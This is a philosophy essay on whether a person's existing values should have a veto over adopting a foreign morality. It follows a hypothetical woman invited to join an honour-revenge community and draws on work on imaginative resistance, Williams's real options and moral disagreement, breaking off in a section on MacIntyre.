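# Should Your Existing Values Have a Veto over Adopting a Foreign Morality?

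## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People sometimes come to understand a morality very different from their own and then have to decide whether to live by it. Emigrants, religious converts and people who marry into a family with other ideas about right and wrong can all face this choice. The question of how much authority their existing values should have over the decision belongs to ethics, the study of how to live, and to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. It is difficult because nobody can decide without valuing something, and the values a person already holds are the ones in dispute.

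Suppose Ana, who prizes mercy, goes to live for two years in a mountain community whose morality prizes honour and requires revenge. When an outsider kills a member of a household, someone from that household must kill in return, or the household loses its good name. At first Ana sees only cruelty. By the end of the second year she can tell which insults require a response and which a sensible person ignores, and she understands what her neighbours admire in a man who risks his life for a dead brother. Then the elders ask her to join them by sincerely adopting their way of judging and acting on it when her turn comes.

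### What would change if she joined

Much of what happened to Ana in those two years was ordinary learning. She thought one killing was a murder over land until a neighbour explained that it was retaliation for an earlier killing and that both households now considered the matter closed. This changed her understanding of the event but not her values.

In another, larger shift, Ana began to suspect that the near certainty of revenge keeps killings down in the valley, which has no courts. If she is right, someone who cares only about mercy might support the custom, but only as a means to mercy, and would drop it once a working court arrived. Coming to support revenge for this reason is a change of means rather than a value change, which is a change in what a person values for its own sake. Ana's values would have changed if she had come to think that a brother owes the dead man revenge even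 where it protects nobody, and had cared about his paying that debt.

The philosophers David Strohmaier and Michael Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), illustrate the same distinction with a lottery. Someone who has no preference between two tickets learns that the left one has won, and now wants the left one. She wanted a winning ticket all along, so her new preference derives from an old one and the news. They call a preference fundamental if no further preference grounds or justifies it, and a fundamental change occurs when a person gains, loses or alters such a preference. News can also cause a fundamental change without supplying any reason for it. Their example is a sociable person who loses all taste for company after a letter tells her that a loved one has died. Nothing she wanted before, combined with that fact, gives her a reason to prefer solitude. So if Ana came back from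 a friend's funeral wanting revenge, we could not conclude that only her means had changed just because she had learned something there.

Some economists have doubted that tastes ever change at this level. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that people's underlying preferences are stable and much the same in everyone, and they explained changing fashions by an unchanging wish for social distinction. Similarly, one could say that Ana has always wanted the respect of those around her and has merely moved to a place where revenge earns it. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that even if a stable-preference model can be given for a case, it may not be the right account of it. That seems fair, because a wish for respect might explain why Ana would conform while her neighbours watched, but not why she would feel bound to act when nobody could ever find out.

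### Existing values, foreign moralities and adoption

Ana's existing values are what she cares about and judges right when she makes the decision, including her values about what sort of person to be. These values may conflict. Besides valuing mercy, she may feel strong loyalty to the people who took her in and dislike flinching from things merely because they are strange. Her existing values may also differ from the ones she arrived with, since two years may already have changed them.

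A foreign morality is a moral outlook whose basic commitments conflict with the agent's own and cannot be derived from them. The duty of revenge meets both conditions. If the community had a demanding code of hospitality, Ana might be unable to derive it from anything she believed, but it would not be foreign in this sense because she could adopt it without giving anything up. Nor would it be foreign if a friend at home persuaded her that mercy forbids harsh words as well as harsh deeds. She would have to change her habits, but only by following her own commitment further.

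To entertain a morality is to think and imagine in its terms without letting it govern your choices. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the British philosopher Bernard Williams described such a person as a sympathetic observer who can follow a community's use of its ethical concepts, anticipate how its members will apply them and even join their discussions, although the concepts are not his own. Ana in her second year is an observer of this kind.

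To adopt a morality is to come to judge, feel and act by it as one's own. Robbie Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, discusses Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing. For Scheffler, someone who values a thing for its own sake believes it is good or worthy, is prone to a range of emotions about it, experiences those emotions as appropriate, and treats considerations about it as reasons for action. For Ana, adoption would mean believing that revenge is worthy, feeling shame at an unanswered insult, experiencing that shame as deserved rather than as a nervous habit caught from her neighbours, and treating the insult as a reason to act.

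Kubala himself argues that the belief can be missing while everything else is in place. His character Rafael thinks professional sport is worthless. Living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he gets caught up in it, follows the players, is dejected when Germany loses and thinks his dejection is perfectly fitting. Yet he still denies that football is a worthy pursuit. Football matters far less than killing, but if Kubala is right about the psychology, a person could acquire most of a morality before deciding anything. By the time the elders invite Ana, she might already burn at insults while still believing in mercy.

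We also need to ask whether Ana could adopt her hosts' morality at all. In Williams's sense, an outlook is a real option for people if they could live by it in their actual circumstances and keep their hold on reality. He thought the life of a medieval samurai is not a real option for anyone now alive. By contrast, Ana's hosts live by their morality all around her, and she has a place among them if she wants it.

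### Three meanings of "my values stopped me"

Suppose Ana declines and later explains that her values stopped her. She might be reporting an inability, meaning that she could not get the words of the oath out. She might be reporting an influence, meaning that her attachment to mercy helped cause her refusal, as her upbringing or homesickness might have. Or she might be claiming authority for her values, meaning that they had the right to settle the matter, so joining against them would have been a mistake even if she had been able and somewhat tempted to do it.

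Influence is the easiest of these to study. *Basic values as a motivational framework relating individual values with acculturation strategies*, a study of Arab immigrants and refugees, found that immigrants who put more weight on openness to change were more likely to favour assimilating. Those who put more weight on conservation, which includes values such as tradition and security, were less likely to favour it. So existing values do seem to shape how people respond to a new culture. The finding doesn't settle whether those who held back were right to, or whether those who assimilated should have given their existing values more weight. Political thought makes a similar distinction between power, which a usurper can have, and the right to rule, which a lawful ruler can have even without power. A veto here means the authority to block adoption, however strong the reasons in its favour.

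Inability is harder to place, because "I can't" has a moral use as well as a psychological one. Williams's essay *Moral incapacity* (online edition 2010) is about the moral use, in which an incapacity expresses a person's moral life, as when people say, usually as praise, that someone was not capable of such a thing. Roman Altshuler sets out the contrast in a chapter of Perry and Herrera's collection *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2013). A psychological incapacity works like a physical one. The person takes it as given when she deliberates, and she would fail if she tried to act against it. For example, a person who cannot eat the brains of a living monkey plans her dinner around that fact. A moral incapacity is instead a conclusion she reaches by deliberating, and she will not try to act against it. She discovers this incapacity by thinking the case through, and it is something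 about herself that she did not choose on the spot and cannot drop at will.

Not every case of moral incapacity involves visible deliberation. Altshuler discusses a revolutionary who decides, for what seem to him good reasons, to shoot a traitor and then finds that he cannot pull the trigger. On Williams's view, this may still be a moral incapacity if deliberation starting from the man's own dispositions could have led him to "I cannot do this". Clark's *Moral incapacity and deliberation* (1999) defends a similar reply to apparent counterexamples. Ana's throat closed at the oath because of mercy, so her silence could be an incapacity of this sort.

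Even so, a moral incapacity does not by itself have authority. Altshuler gives the example of a person committed to making others suffer for his own pleasure. Moral prohibitions clash with this man's character, and he may be unwilling to obey them, but nobody would count that as an objection to the prohibitions. An objection would have to show that the parts of his character that conflict with the prohibitions have the authority to override them. The same holds for people with gentler characters. Ana cannot bring herself to join, but an argument for her veto must also show that the values stopping her have that authority.

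### Utility

Some arguments about value change use utility, a number for how good an outcome is by a given set of values. Better outcomes have higher utility. When an option's outcome is uncertain, decision theorists calculate its expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

Suppose the main risk of joining is that Ana's new household gets drawn into a feud and she has to take part in a killing. We can set the utility of going home at 0 under either morality. The other figures, all invented, might be as follows.

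| | Ana joins, no feud | Ana joins, feud |
|---|---|---|
| Utility by her existing values | 6 | −20 |
| Utility by the honour morality | 6 | 4 |

If the chance of a feud is 20 per cent, joining has an expected utility by her existing values of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−20) = 0.8. That is slightly better than going home, because she loves the place and will probably never have to kill. If she learns that the chance is 40 per cent, the figure falls to 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−20) = −4.4, and she should leave. Learning this fact changes the probabilities but not the utilities in the table. A change in her values would instead move her from the upper row to the lower, where joining at the same 40 per cent risk is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2. The calculation depends on which row is used and cannot determine which one to use.

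### Four possible answers

One answer gives existing values an absolute veto. If Ana's existing values condemn the foreign morality, she must not adopt it, whatever reasons there are in its favor. This answer is attractive because it protects people from being charmed or worn down into becoming someone they now think wicked.

A defeasible veto also blocks adoption, but it can be overturned for specified reasons, such as proof that her attachment to mercy rests on a factual mistake. This keeps most of the protection while allowing people whose present values are bad to change them.

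Existing values might instead carry weight, counting for or against adoption, though other considerations can outweigh them. This view is appealing because a person's present self is not the only one with a stake in the choice. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate, Richard Pettigrew treats a person as something like a collective of past, present and future selves, and argues that the present self owes the later ones some consideration when making a decision.

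The remaining possibility is that existing values have no standing. Mercy counts only if it is right, and the fact that Ana holds it counts for nothing. This view is attractive to anyone who remembers how confidently people have held terrible values.

A defeasible veto can look like a very heavy weight, and the two often lead to the same verdict, but they differ in what can override them. Enough considerations of any kind can outweigh a heavy weight, so a warm welcome, a good house and the affection of her neighbours might together be sufficient. But only certain reasons can overturn a defeasible veto, and unless these considerations are among them, they have no effect, however many there are.

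Anyone who holds the weighing view also has to explain what makes a point of utility by one morality equal to a point by the other. At a 40 per cent risk of feud, equal weights on the two rows give 0.5 × (−4.4) + 0.5 × 5.2 = 0.4, just enough for Ana to join. If the weight on her existing values rises to 0.6, the total is −0.56, so she goes home. But the units in each row are arbitrary. If every figure in the honour row is multiplied by ten, the row still ranks all the options and gambles exactly as before, yet the total at the 0.6 weight becomes 18.16, and Ana joins.

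### Realism and subjectivism

How plausible each answer looks depends on what moral claims are about. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone values. On the realist picture, as Kirwin describes it in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, people discover value by looking out on the world and seeing what is already there. Subjectivism is the view that what an agent should value depends on the agent's own attitudes, usually corrected in some way, for example to what she would want if she knew all the facts.

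An example that Kirwin takes from the philosopher Mark Schroeder favours the subjectivist. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley hates it, so if there is dancing at a party, Ronnie has a reason to go and Bradley has a reason to stay away. Their reasons seem to differ because their psychologies do. Realists usually concede cases like this one, but they deny that mercy and revenge are like dancing.

If realism is true, there may be a fact about whether a brother owes the dead man revenge, and Ana's present values could be mistaken about it. An absolute veto then risks preventing her from correcting the mistake, which makes the view that her values have no standing much more appealing. But she has to look for the fact using the moral judgement she already has, and her commitment to mercy shapes that judgement throughout.

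If subjectivism is true, it is hard to see how Ana's attitudes could have no standing, since nothing else could give anything standing. But that doesn't give them a veto. Her attitudes include loyalty to her hosts and curiosity about their life as well as mercy, and if she joins them she will later have other attitudes that are just as much her own. A subjectivist has to say which of these count and why, and whether it matters that she has examined her current attitudes and still approves of them. On some versions of subjectivism, the attitudes that count are the ones Ana would have if she were better informed, which might differ from those she has now.

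## Entertaining a morality without adopting it

To decide sensibly about her hosts' morality, Ana first has to understand it partly from the inside. She has to see why her neighbours think an insult calls for an answer, while still being guided by mercy in her own choices. If her existing values prevented even this, they would block adoption before she had heard the case for it, and before anyone could ask whether they had the authority to block it.

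Much of the relevant work concerns fiction. Readers will usually imagine things they don't believe when a novelist asks them to, but they tend to resist when a story presents as right something they think is wicked.

### Hume's refusal and the Giselda sentence

David Hume described this reaction in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He could put up with old poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring and kings cook their own dinners, and with poems that rest on mistaken theories of the world. But he could not accept a poet who described vicious conduct with no sign of disapproval, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* recounts. "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments," he wrote. He could not enjoy such a poem, though he was ready to excuse the poet because of the manners of the age.

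Hume was making two claims. "I cannot" means that he is unable to enter into the sentiments, and "nor is it proper" means that he ought not to even if he could. Only the second claim gives his values any authority. He also objected to wickedness in poems only when he disagreed with the poet's moral judgment of it, so a poet may depict murderers as long as poet and reader agree about murder.

In 1994 Richard Moran named the phenomenon "imaginative resistance", and Kendall Walton discussed what became its standard example, a sentence saying that Giselda "did the right thing" in killing her baby because, "after all, it was a girl". Tamar Szabó Gendler presented the phenomenon as a puzzle in 2000. Authors normally decide what is true in their stories, so if an author writes that a mouse can talk, it can. But readers of the sentence about Giselda conclude only that the narrator thinks killing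 baby girls is right, not that it is right in the story. Gendler called this a "doubling of the narrator". Readers notice a person with opinions behind the story and want to disagree with that person.

In 2004, Brian Weatherson pointed out two difficulties here. Readers may find it hard to imagine that Giselda did right, and they may also refuse to accept that, in the story, she did. Walton agreed that these can occur separately, since a reader can recognise that something is true in a story without imagining it.

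### Unable or unwilling

Walton suspected that readers cannot imagine such things. Whether an act is right depends on other facts about it, and he thought we cannot understand how this dependence could be different from what we believe it is. A reader can imagine many odd facts about Giselda's town, but not that a baby's being a girl makes it right to kill her.

Jonathan Weinberg and Aaron Meskin proposed a psychological mechanism with the same result. In their model, a reader can choose to add any claim to what she is imagining, but the system that produces her moral judgements about real events also works on imagined ones. That system produces the judgement that Giselda did wrong from the facts of the story. The judgement conflicts with the claim the reader was trying to imagine, and she stops imagining the claim. If they are right, Ana's existing values operate in her imagination whether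 she wants them to or not.

Gendler argued that readers are unwilling rather than unable. To show that people can imagine impossible things, she wrote a story, *The Tower of Goldbach*, in which twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven. She thought readers could imagine this by attending to one part at a time. To explain their unwillingness, she pointed out that people learn about the actual world from realistic fiction. A novel about doctors, for example, may teach them about thyroid disease. With Giselda, readers feel that the author wants them to adopt a way of looking at the actual world, and they decline. On this account, resistance is a precaution that a person could presumably relax for a good enough reason, such as having to decide whether to join a community.

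Gregory Currie explained this reluctance by appeal to desire. He argued that imagining a killing to be right involves imagining wanting it, and that people can imagine wanting something only if they have an actual desire to build on. A perfectly gentle person might therefore be unable to imagine it, but Ana probably could, since she has presumably wanted revenge at some point.

Ana may not have to choose between these explanations. Emine Hande Tuna thinks inability and unwillingness explain different things. On her account, we can't imagine a deviant morality panoramically, with everything in the story held together consistently. We could imagine it selectively, a piece at a time, but often don't want to. This seems to describe Ana's position fairly. She can follow the logic of a single feud from insult to burial, but she can't fit it together with everything else she thinks about killing.

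Some evidence supports each side. *Empirically investigating imaginative resistance*, by the psychologist Jessica Black, describes two large studies in which people rated how able and how willing they were to imagine various worlds. The two ratings were about the same for fantasy worlds, but people were less willing than able to imagine morally deviant ones, as Gendler would expect. However, people were estimating their own abilities, and someone who has declined to try may not know whether she would have succeeded.

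Another of Black's studies comes closer to testing that. She and her colleagues asked participants to describe a world in which the sentence about Giselda was true. The participants wrote more words than they did for two scenarios unrelated to morality, so they seem to have been trying. But they were more likely to say afterwards that they had failed, and that Giselda had not done the right thing even in the world they had just invented. So at least some of the difficulty is probably not reluctance. It also can't all come from distrust of the author, since the participants wrote the descriptions themselves.

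### Imagining that it is right and imagining someone who thinks so

In *Emotion in imaginative resistance* (2021), Campbell, Kidder and colleagues had participants read stories with no harm, with harm, or with harm and a statement that it was morally justified. In the first study, of 176 people, participants resisted the idea that the harm could be acceptable in the world of the story, whatever the story's author claimed, but they did not resist imagining that the person who did the harm believed it was acceptable.

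A second study, with 167 participants, replicated this. It also found the most resistance among people who felt worse when they imagined harm and who were low in either trait anxiety or trait psychopathy. The same emotional pattern appeared in a third study of 210 people, in which the harms ranged from hurt feelings to killing.

So Ana may be unable to imagine that a brother owes the dead man revenge, yet easily imagine that her neighbours believe he does. That is enough for her to work out which insults count, who has to answer them, and when a household may honourably let the matter drop, without accepting, even in imagination, that any insult justifies a killing. When an elder explains the custom to her, the doubling that spoils a novel does no damage, because he is a real person and his opinions are what she is trying to learn.

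It is less clear that this amounts to thinking in the morality's own terms. We can imagine that a killer feels justified just by adding a fact about him, as we might add that he is left-handed. Moran distinguished hypothetical imagining, in which we assume something and see what follows, from dramatic imagining, in which we try on a point of view. Elisabeth Camp has since described a perspective as an open-ended disposition to notice, explain and respond to things, which a person can extend to new situations. This standard is demanding, but Ana seems to meet it by her second year. If a stranger makes a joke at a wedding and the room goes quiet, she feels the insult before anyone explains it, and she knows who will have to speak first. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre compares this fluency to having a second first language.

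None of this requires her to agree that the stranger deserves to die. It seems that a person can reason within a foreign morality without accepting it. Her existing values obstruct the further step of believing its claims, even when those claims are only about an imaginary world.

### Is moral content special?

Some apparent moral resistance may be a reaction to strangeness. In *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*, Kim, Kneer and Stuart tested this online with 845 participants in the United States. Each participant read one short scenario containing an odd claim. Half of the scenarios made an evaluative claim, about morality, humour or beauty, and the other half made a descriptive one. Each claim came in four strengths. In the beauty scenario, a student of Picasso's has left behind a single canvas, painted entirely in the yellow of the McDonald's arches, which is described as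 anything from somewhat beautiful to one of the most beautiful works ever made.

Participants rated whether they would accept the claim as true in a work of fiction, how difficult it was to imagine, and how far it was possible to imagine at all. They also rated how unusual and surprising the claim was, and how much a world where it was true would differ from ours. Kim and colleagues combined this second set of ratings into a "weirdness" score and tested how much of the variation in people's answers it could explain.

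| | Variation explained by weirdness | Added by evaluative or descriptive type |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of imagining | 27.0% | 1.9% |
| Possibility of imagining | 24.2% | 2.6% |
| Acceptance as true in the fiction | 6.1% | 13.2% |

How hard people found a claim to imagine thus depended much more on how weird it was than on whether it was about values. Whether they would accept it as true in the story depended more on whether it was about values. Only one of the three evaluative scenarios was about morality, so the study is better evidence about values in general than about morality. Still, the result agrees with what Campbell and colleagues found, since their participants also resisted changing their minds about what was true in the story's world.

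If this carries over to life in the valley, part of Ana's difficulty should fade by itself. Kim and colleagues suggest that weirdness depends partly on a person's past experience, and after two years feuds are no longer unusual to Ana. Her reluctance to accept that the killings are right may not fade in the same way.

Other philosophers deny that there is any puzzle. In 2005 Kathleen Stock argued that readers balk at the sentence about Giselda because it comes without a context. If every girl who is allowed to live in Giselda's town faces unspeakable slavery, the sentence is easy enough to imagine. The objection is that such sentences carry what Weatherson calls an implicit "that's all", so the author has given the baby's sex as the whole reason, and Stock has supplied a different one.

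Another drawback of Stock's example as a model for Ana is that the added context makes the killing look like a terrible act of mercy, so readers can accept it by the values they already have. Similarly, if Ana imagines approving of revenge because it prevents worse bloodshed, she is only imagining a new means to mercy and has not begun to entertain the foreign morality.

The critics have a point that the examples are artificial. Black spent hours looking for short published fiction that plainly presents an immoral act as right, and found only one passage explicit enough to use, in Haruki Murakami's *1Q84*. Edmund Dain goes further in *Sympathy for the Devil* (2020), arguing that moral imagination, like all imagination, is limited only by what is logically or conceptually possible, and that those who treat resistance as a puzzle overlook fiction's role in shaping moral thought.

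If Dain is right, Ana's existing values are no barrier at this stage, and she can imagine anything in the honour morality that makes sense. Walton could argue that a whole valley living by this morality shows only that people can believe it, not that it makes sense. He and Dain would disagree about whether its truth is conceivable, and fieldwork can't settle that.

### Real and notional confrontations

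A reader who balks at Giselda can close the book, but the elders are waiting for Ana's answer. Williams thought this sort of difference affects what we can usefully say about another outlook. In his terms, two outlooks are in real confrontation when each is a real option for the same group of people, because they either already live by it or could go over to it. The confrontation is notional when people know about both outlooks but at least one is not a real option.

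To adopt a foreign morality, people must not only be sincere but also be able to live by it in their actual circumstances without extensive self-deception. They can be wrong about whether they could. Some people, misled by fantasy, think they could live by an outlook when they couldn't, and others fail to see what adopting one could offer them.

Moving from one way of life to another may also be possible in only one direction. Williams thought that members of surviving traditional societies can adopt some version of modern technological life, but that their life is not a real option for us, however much we might long for it. One reason is that people who have learned to reflect on their society cannot deliberately unlearn this. Someone who set out to reflect less could succeed only by forgetting that she had planned to.

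This complicates Ana's case. She has a house and a welcome in the valley, so there is no social obstacle to her adopting its morality. But she also knows about courts, and can think of several reasons why a place without them might come to prize revenge. Some of her neighbours may know all this and keep the custom anyway, and if so, perhaps she could too. But if she could join them only by never again asking why a brother's death demands a killing and a friend's does not, Williams would say their outlook is not a real option for her.

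Williams did not conclude that people should stop judging outlooks they cannot share. When members of a culture without human sacrifice meet one that practises it and are horrified, they have not misunderstood anything. They see a captive being deliberately killed, and their ethical reactions properly extend to that. But Williams thought it matters whether a disagreement leaves anything to resolve about how either group will live. Our disagreement with a Bronze Age chief leaves nothing to resolve, since we cannot live as he did and cannot influence him. Williams therefore saw room for what he called the relativism of distance, on which we apply words like "right" and "wrong" to an outlook only in real confrontations, not in notional ones.

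He meant this to apply to whole outlooks rather than single practices, and he thought justice might be an exception, because past societies had their own ideas of justice and ours partly descend from them. We can also sometimes judge a view that we could no longer adopt. Nobody today could live as a convinced believer in phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, but we readily call the theory false because it conflicts with a lot of what we know.

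Miranda Fricker (2010), in *The relativism of blame and Williams's relativism of distance*, finds the position unconvincing and perhaps incoherent, though she thinks the rest of Williams's moral philosophy can do without it. Heysse (2010), in *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices*, makes an objection that bears more directly on Ana. Williams wrote that all confrontations between cultures today must be real. If so, Heysse points out, "going over" cannot be what makes a confrontation real, because we can't envisage going over to some present-day outlooks at all. These outlooks still confront us because we have to share a planet with the people who hold them.

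Heysse also doubts that distance prevents us from appraising other ways of life. We admire the painters of the past although it would be silly to try to paint exactly as they did, and he thinks we can similarly recognise an excellence in past ways of life that we can no longer achieve ourselves. Williams tended to treat such admiration as a kind of fairy tale about people we don't really understand. He may often be right, but it is hard to see why this must always be so.

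Heysse's correction separates Ana's ability to adopt the honour morality from her standing to judge it. Even if she could never adopt it, her neighbours' feuds can kill people she knows, so she has good reason to ask whether her neighbours are right. She can entertain their outlook without suspending her judgement of it.

### When the outlook is a live option

*Real Moral Options and Imaginative Resistance* (2026), a paper in the *British Journal of Aesthetics*, applies Williams's distinction to fiction. It proposes that people resist a work partly because they see its outlook as both immoral and a live option, which is a separate matter from how far the outlook departs from their own beliefs. This may explain why readers easily enter into the morality of Homer's *Iliad*, where men kill for honour, but strongly resist contemporary fiction that presents racism or Russian imperial aggression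 as justified.

The suggestion is plausible, but the *Iliad* also differs from a contemporary novel in genre, and in experiments that Shen-yi Liao and colleagues published in 2014, changing the genre changed how much people resisted the same claim. Hume's reaction also fits the suggestion poorly, because the poets he could not stomach wrote in an earlier age whose morality he had no prospect of adopting. A better test would keep the story and the deed the same and vary only whether readers thought that people like them might come to live that way.

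If the proposal is right, Ana's two years have had opposite effects on her imagination. The feuds have become less strange to her, which should make them easier to imagine as right. But the elders' invitation means she might actually live by the honour morality, which should make them harder to imagine as right. A saga about revenge that moved her deeply when she read it at home could repel her when her host tells it the night before she has to answer.

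### What a refusal to imagine is evidence of

If this happens and Ana takes her revulsion as a sign that the honour morality is wrong, she is relying on a reaction that varies with things irrelevant to right and wrong. In *Measuring the unimaginable*, Black and Jennifer Barnes developed a questionnaire to measure how prone people are to imaginative resistance. Its scores helped to predict how easily people could imagine morally deviant scenarios, even after allowing for gender, political orientation and three related measures. Black reports that people who are more easily disgusted tend to resist more, and that resistance is linked even more strongly with concern about moral purity. If Ana were less easily disgusted, she might be able to imagine more, but that wouldn't change whether revenge is right.

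Prejudice can have the same effect. Adriana Clavel-Vazquez argues that audiences warm to seriously wicked heroes, such as Walter White in *Breaking Bad*, much more readily than to equally wicked heroines, because the heroines also violate gender expectations. Adam Green suggests that when people meet a position their moral community treats as unacceptable, they stop deliberating and start reaffirming that it is off limits. Ana's revulsion could reflect what people back home would think of her.

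A lack of resistance is no more reliable. Bradford Skow recalls reading *My Side of the Mountain*, a children's novel in which a fourteen-year-old boy runs away to live alone in the forest. His father turns up months later, admires how he is living and goes home the next day. Skow did not question this when he first read it, and he thinks most readers don't, although many would call it bad parenting if asked. On his view, readers resist a moral judgement only when they are thinking about whether it is correct. So the fact that Ana once enjoyed her neighbours' stories easily is not evidence for their morality either.

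She might still have a good reason to stop imagining. People sometimes come to accept ideas by studying them, and if she fears that another winter of these stories will make her less merciful, she may be wise to leave. That fear would give her a reason to protect her current values, and she could act on it without a view on whether the elders are right.

Ana's failure to imagine the killing as right doesn't give her a further reason to believe that revenge killing is wrong. The best case for trusting her revulsion comes from Weinberg and Meskin's model, in which her own moral judgement blocks her imagination. If her judgement is generally good, the block should count as some evidence. But the block comes from her judgement that revenge killing is wrong, and she already had whatever evidence that judgement provides.

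## Judging one morality from within another

By her second year, Ana can follow her neighbours' reasoning about revenge, and she wants to know whether they are right. If she judges their honour morality by her own standards, it is wrong because it demands killings that mercy forbids. But any morality that conflicts with mercy would fail this test, whatever its merits. An elder could likewise judge Ana's morality by his standards and find it wrong, because it lets a man act as though he owed his murdered brother nothing. Both verdicts seem fixed in advance by the choice of standards.

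To be fairer, Ana could set aside everything she believes about right and wrong and then compare the two moralities. She would still know how many people the feuds kill and what happens to a household that ignores an insult. But she would no longer have any reason to count the deaths against one morality or the disgrace against the other. She can reach a verdict only by using her own standards, which makes the verdict look rigged.

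### Setting everything aside

Philosophers who study disagreement have worked out in some detail what happens when people set their own views aside, usually starting with simpler cases than Ana's. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) imagines two friends who judge a long series of races and consider themselves equally good at it. When they disagree about a race, Elga argues, each should think the other is equally likely to be right. If you instead gave yourself a 70 per cent chance each time, then after a hundred disagreements you would expect to have been right about seventy times. You would conclude that you were the better judge only by comparing your answers with your friend's.

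For this to work, you need an opinion of your friend that doesn't depend on the disputed race. Otherwise you could reason that she got this race wrong, so she must have made a mistake. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, defends a general rule against this reasoning. When you assess how far to trust someone who disagrees with you, you should not rely on the disputed belief or on your reasons for it. This is easy with races or arithmetic, because you can look at your friend's record.

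Moral disputes are more entangled with other disagreements. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still expects Beth to be wrong about it, because she thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. A critic might object that Ann should set those views aside too, but Elga replies that Ann would then have no definite opinion of Beth's moral judgement. Similarly, you can say what you would think of Jennifer Lopez if you ignored what the tabloids say about her, but not if you ignored the existence of the Earth, because too much of what you believe about her depends on it.

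The same would happen to Ana if she set aside mercy and everything connected with it. She might conclude that she should be less sure of mercy, since she can't show from neutral ground that she is a better judge than the elders. Vavova argues that this doesn't follow. On a strict rule, you should revise your belief unless you have independent reason to think you are more likely to be right than the person who disagrees. On a milder rule, you should revise it only if you have independent reason to think that person is at least as likely to be right as you are. Suppose Zelda disagrees with you about everything, including the colour of snow. You have no independent reason to trust yourself over her, because the dispute covers every reason you have, so the strict rule would require you to revise all your beliefs. Vavova takes this to be a general scepticism that isn't specific to disagreement,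 and so prefers the milder rule, which doesn't require you to revise your beliefs in response to Zelda.

So Ana's lack of neutral ground gives her no reason to doubt mercy or to trust it. Kieran Setiya has objected that if there is no fact about how reliable your opponent is, there should be no fact about how confident you ought to be, which is hardly better than scepticism. Vavova answers that a theory of disagreement deals with only one kind of evidence. Ana still has whatever other reasons she had for valuing mercy, and whether they are good enough is a separate matter.

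In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova makes a similar argument against the claim that evolution has made our moral beliefs unreliable. The argument seems to apply to upbringing too. Ana may worry that she prizes mercy only because she grew up in a city where the police dealt with murderers. If she can rely on some of her moral beliefs, she can use them to work out whether such a childhood was likely to mislead her about killing, and correct herself if it was. Otherwise she can't tell, because she has no idea what the truth would look like. The elders could say the same about growing up in the valley. Nobody can discover that valuing mercy or honour is a mistake without making some moral assumptions.

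### What Ana and the elders share

But Ana doesn't have to set everything aside, because she and the elders agree about a lot. Vavova compares three people who disagree with you about abortion. A friend agrees with you about every other moral matter, a political opponent disagrees about many of them, and a homicidal sociopath disagrees about all of them. The friend's disagreement should trouble you most, because you have the most independent evidence that her moral judgement is good, and the sociopath's should trouble you least. Vavova thinks Ann should worry more about Beth's opinions than Elga requires, since the two seem to have enough in common to take each other's opinions seriously.

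The elders are much more like the political opponent than the sociopath. They agree with Ana that it is wrong to break a promise, cheat a guest or neglect a child. Suppose one elder has settled a dozen quarrels over water and dowries since Ana arrived, and she has come to think every decision fair, including some she first thought unfair. This is evidence of good moral judgement, regardless of who is right about revenge. So when he says that a brother owes the dead man a killing, she should become at least a little less sure that he is wrong.

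It is hard to say how much less sure. Elga points out that our opinions about which abilities go with good moral judgement are part of our moral outlook. Ana might think that judging killing well requires pity for the victim, while the elder might think it requires having had to answer an insult. They would then disagree about how much his record with water and dowries shows about his judgement of revenge.

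Elga applies the same reasoning to disagreements with our own past and future opinions. After a sudden conversion, a person's earlier and later selves agree on little, and each may be unable to trust the other. If Ana joined the community and came to see her old mercy as timidity, that opinion would be no more neutral than her current one.

### Consulting people who disagree

Ana might accept all this and still feel that letting the elder's opinion move her would be a kind of surrender. In *An Ethics of Uncertainty*, Nguyen (2011) argues that the bare fact that other people disagree still counts for something after you have thought about their arguments, and that the opposite view, which encourages feelings like Ana's, is naive. We use other people to check laboratory results, calculations and old memories because we know that our minds make mistakes, and moral judgement is no less fallible.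 If a thoughtful and decent person still disagrees after you have rechecked your reasoning, you have some evidence that the abilities you used to recheck it are unreliable.

For Nguyen, this kind of checking is nearly the opposite of obedience. A soldier who only follows orders has stopped reasoning morally, whereas someone who compares her conclusions with other people's is doing more moral reasoning. Ana would be obeying if she took the oath because the elders told her to, but she would be checking herself if she noticed that several people she trusts see no cruelty where she does, reconsidered the killings she had thought cruel, and became less certain.

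If she refuses to check, she loses a way of finding her mistakes. *Persistent disagreement*, an article in the Indian magazine Seminar, makes this point with two palaeontologists, Jack and Jill. If Jack can easily dismiss Jill's opinion, her disagreement gives him no reason to re-examine his own or to look for more evidence.

Nguyen's argument partly answers the complaint that judging by one's own standards is rigged. A test is rigged if it can have only one result, but Ana's standards include the belief that careful and decent people are worth listening to, and that belief can lead her to doubt her own view of revenge. The number of such people matters too, although Elga notes that it matters less when they did not reach their conclusions independently. Agreement among ten elders who grew up in the same valley is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers to one another would be,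 and agreement among Ana's friends at home is weaker for the same reason.

Nguyen also thinks that self-doubt should lead to restraint in action, which is harder to apply here. Restraint means killing nobody while she is unsure by Ana's morality, but the elders believe that a brother who holds back because he is unsure has already failed the dead man. Ana could say that she can take revenge later if her doubts pass, but can't bring back someone she has killed. An elder might answer that a household can't easily regain its good name either.

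### MacIntyre's contest between traditions

MacIntyre accepts that nobody can judge moralities from neutral ground outside all traditions, but he denies that we need to. Lutz (2019) explains in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* that, on MacIntyre's view, people learn to reason within traditions, and the members of each tradition have developed their own standards of what is just and rational. A tradition can still fail by its own standards, and its members can notice that it has.

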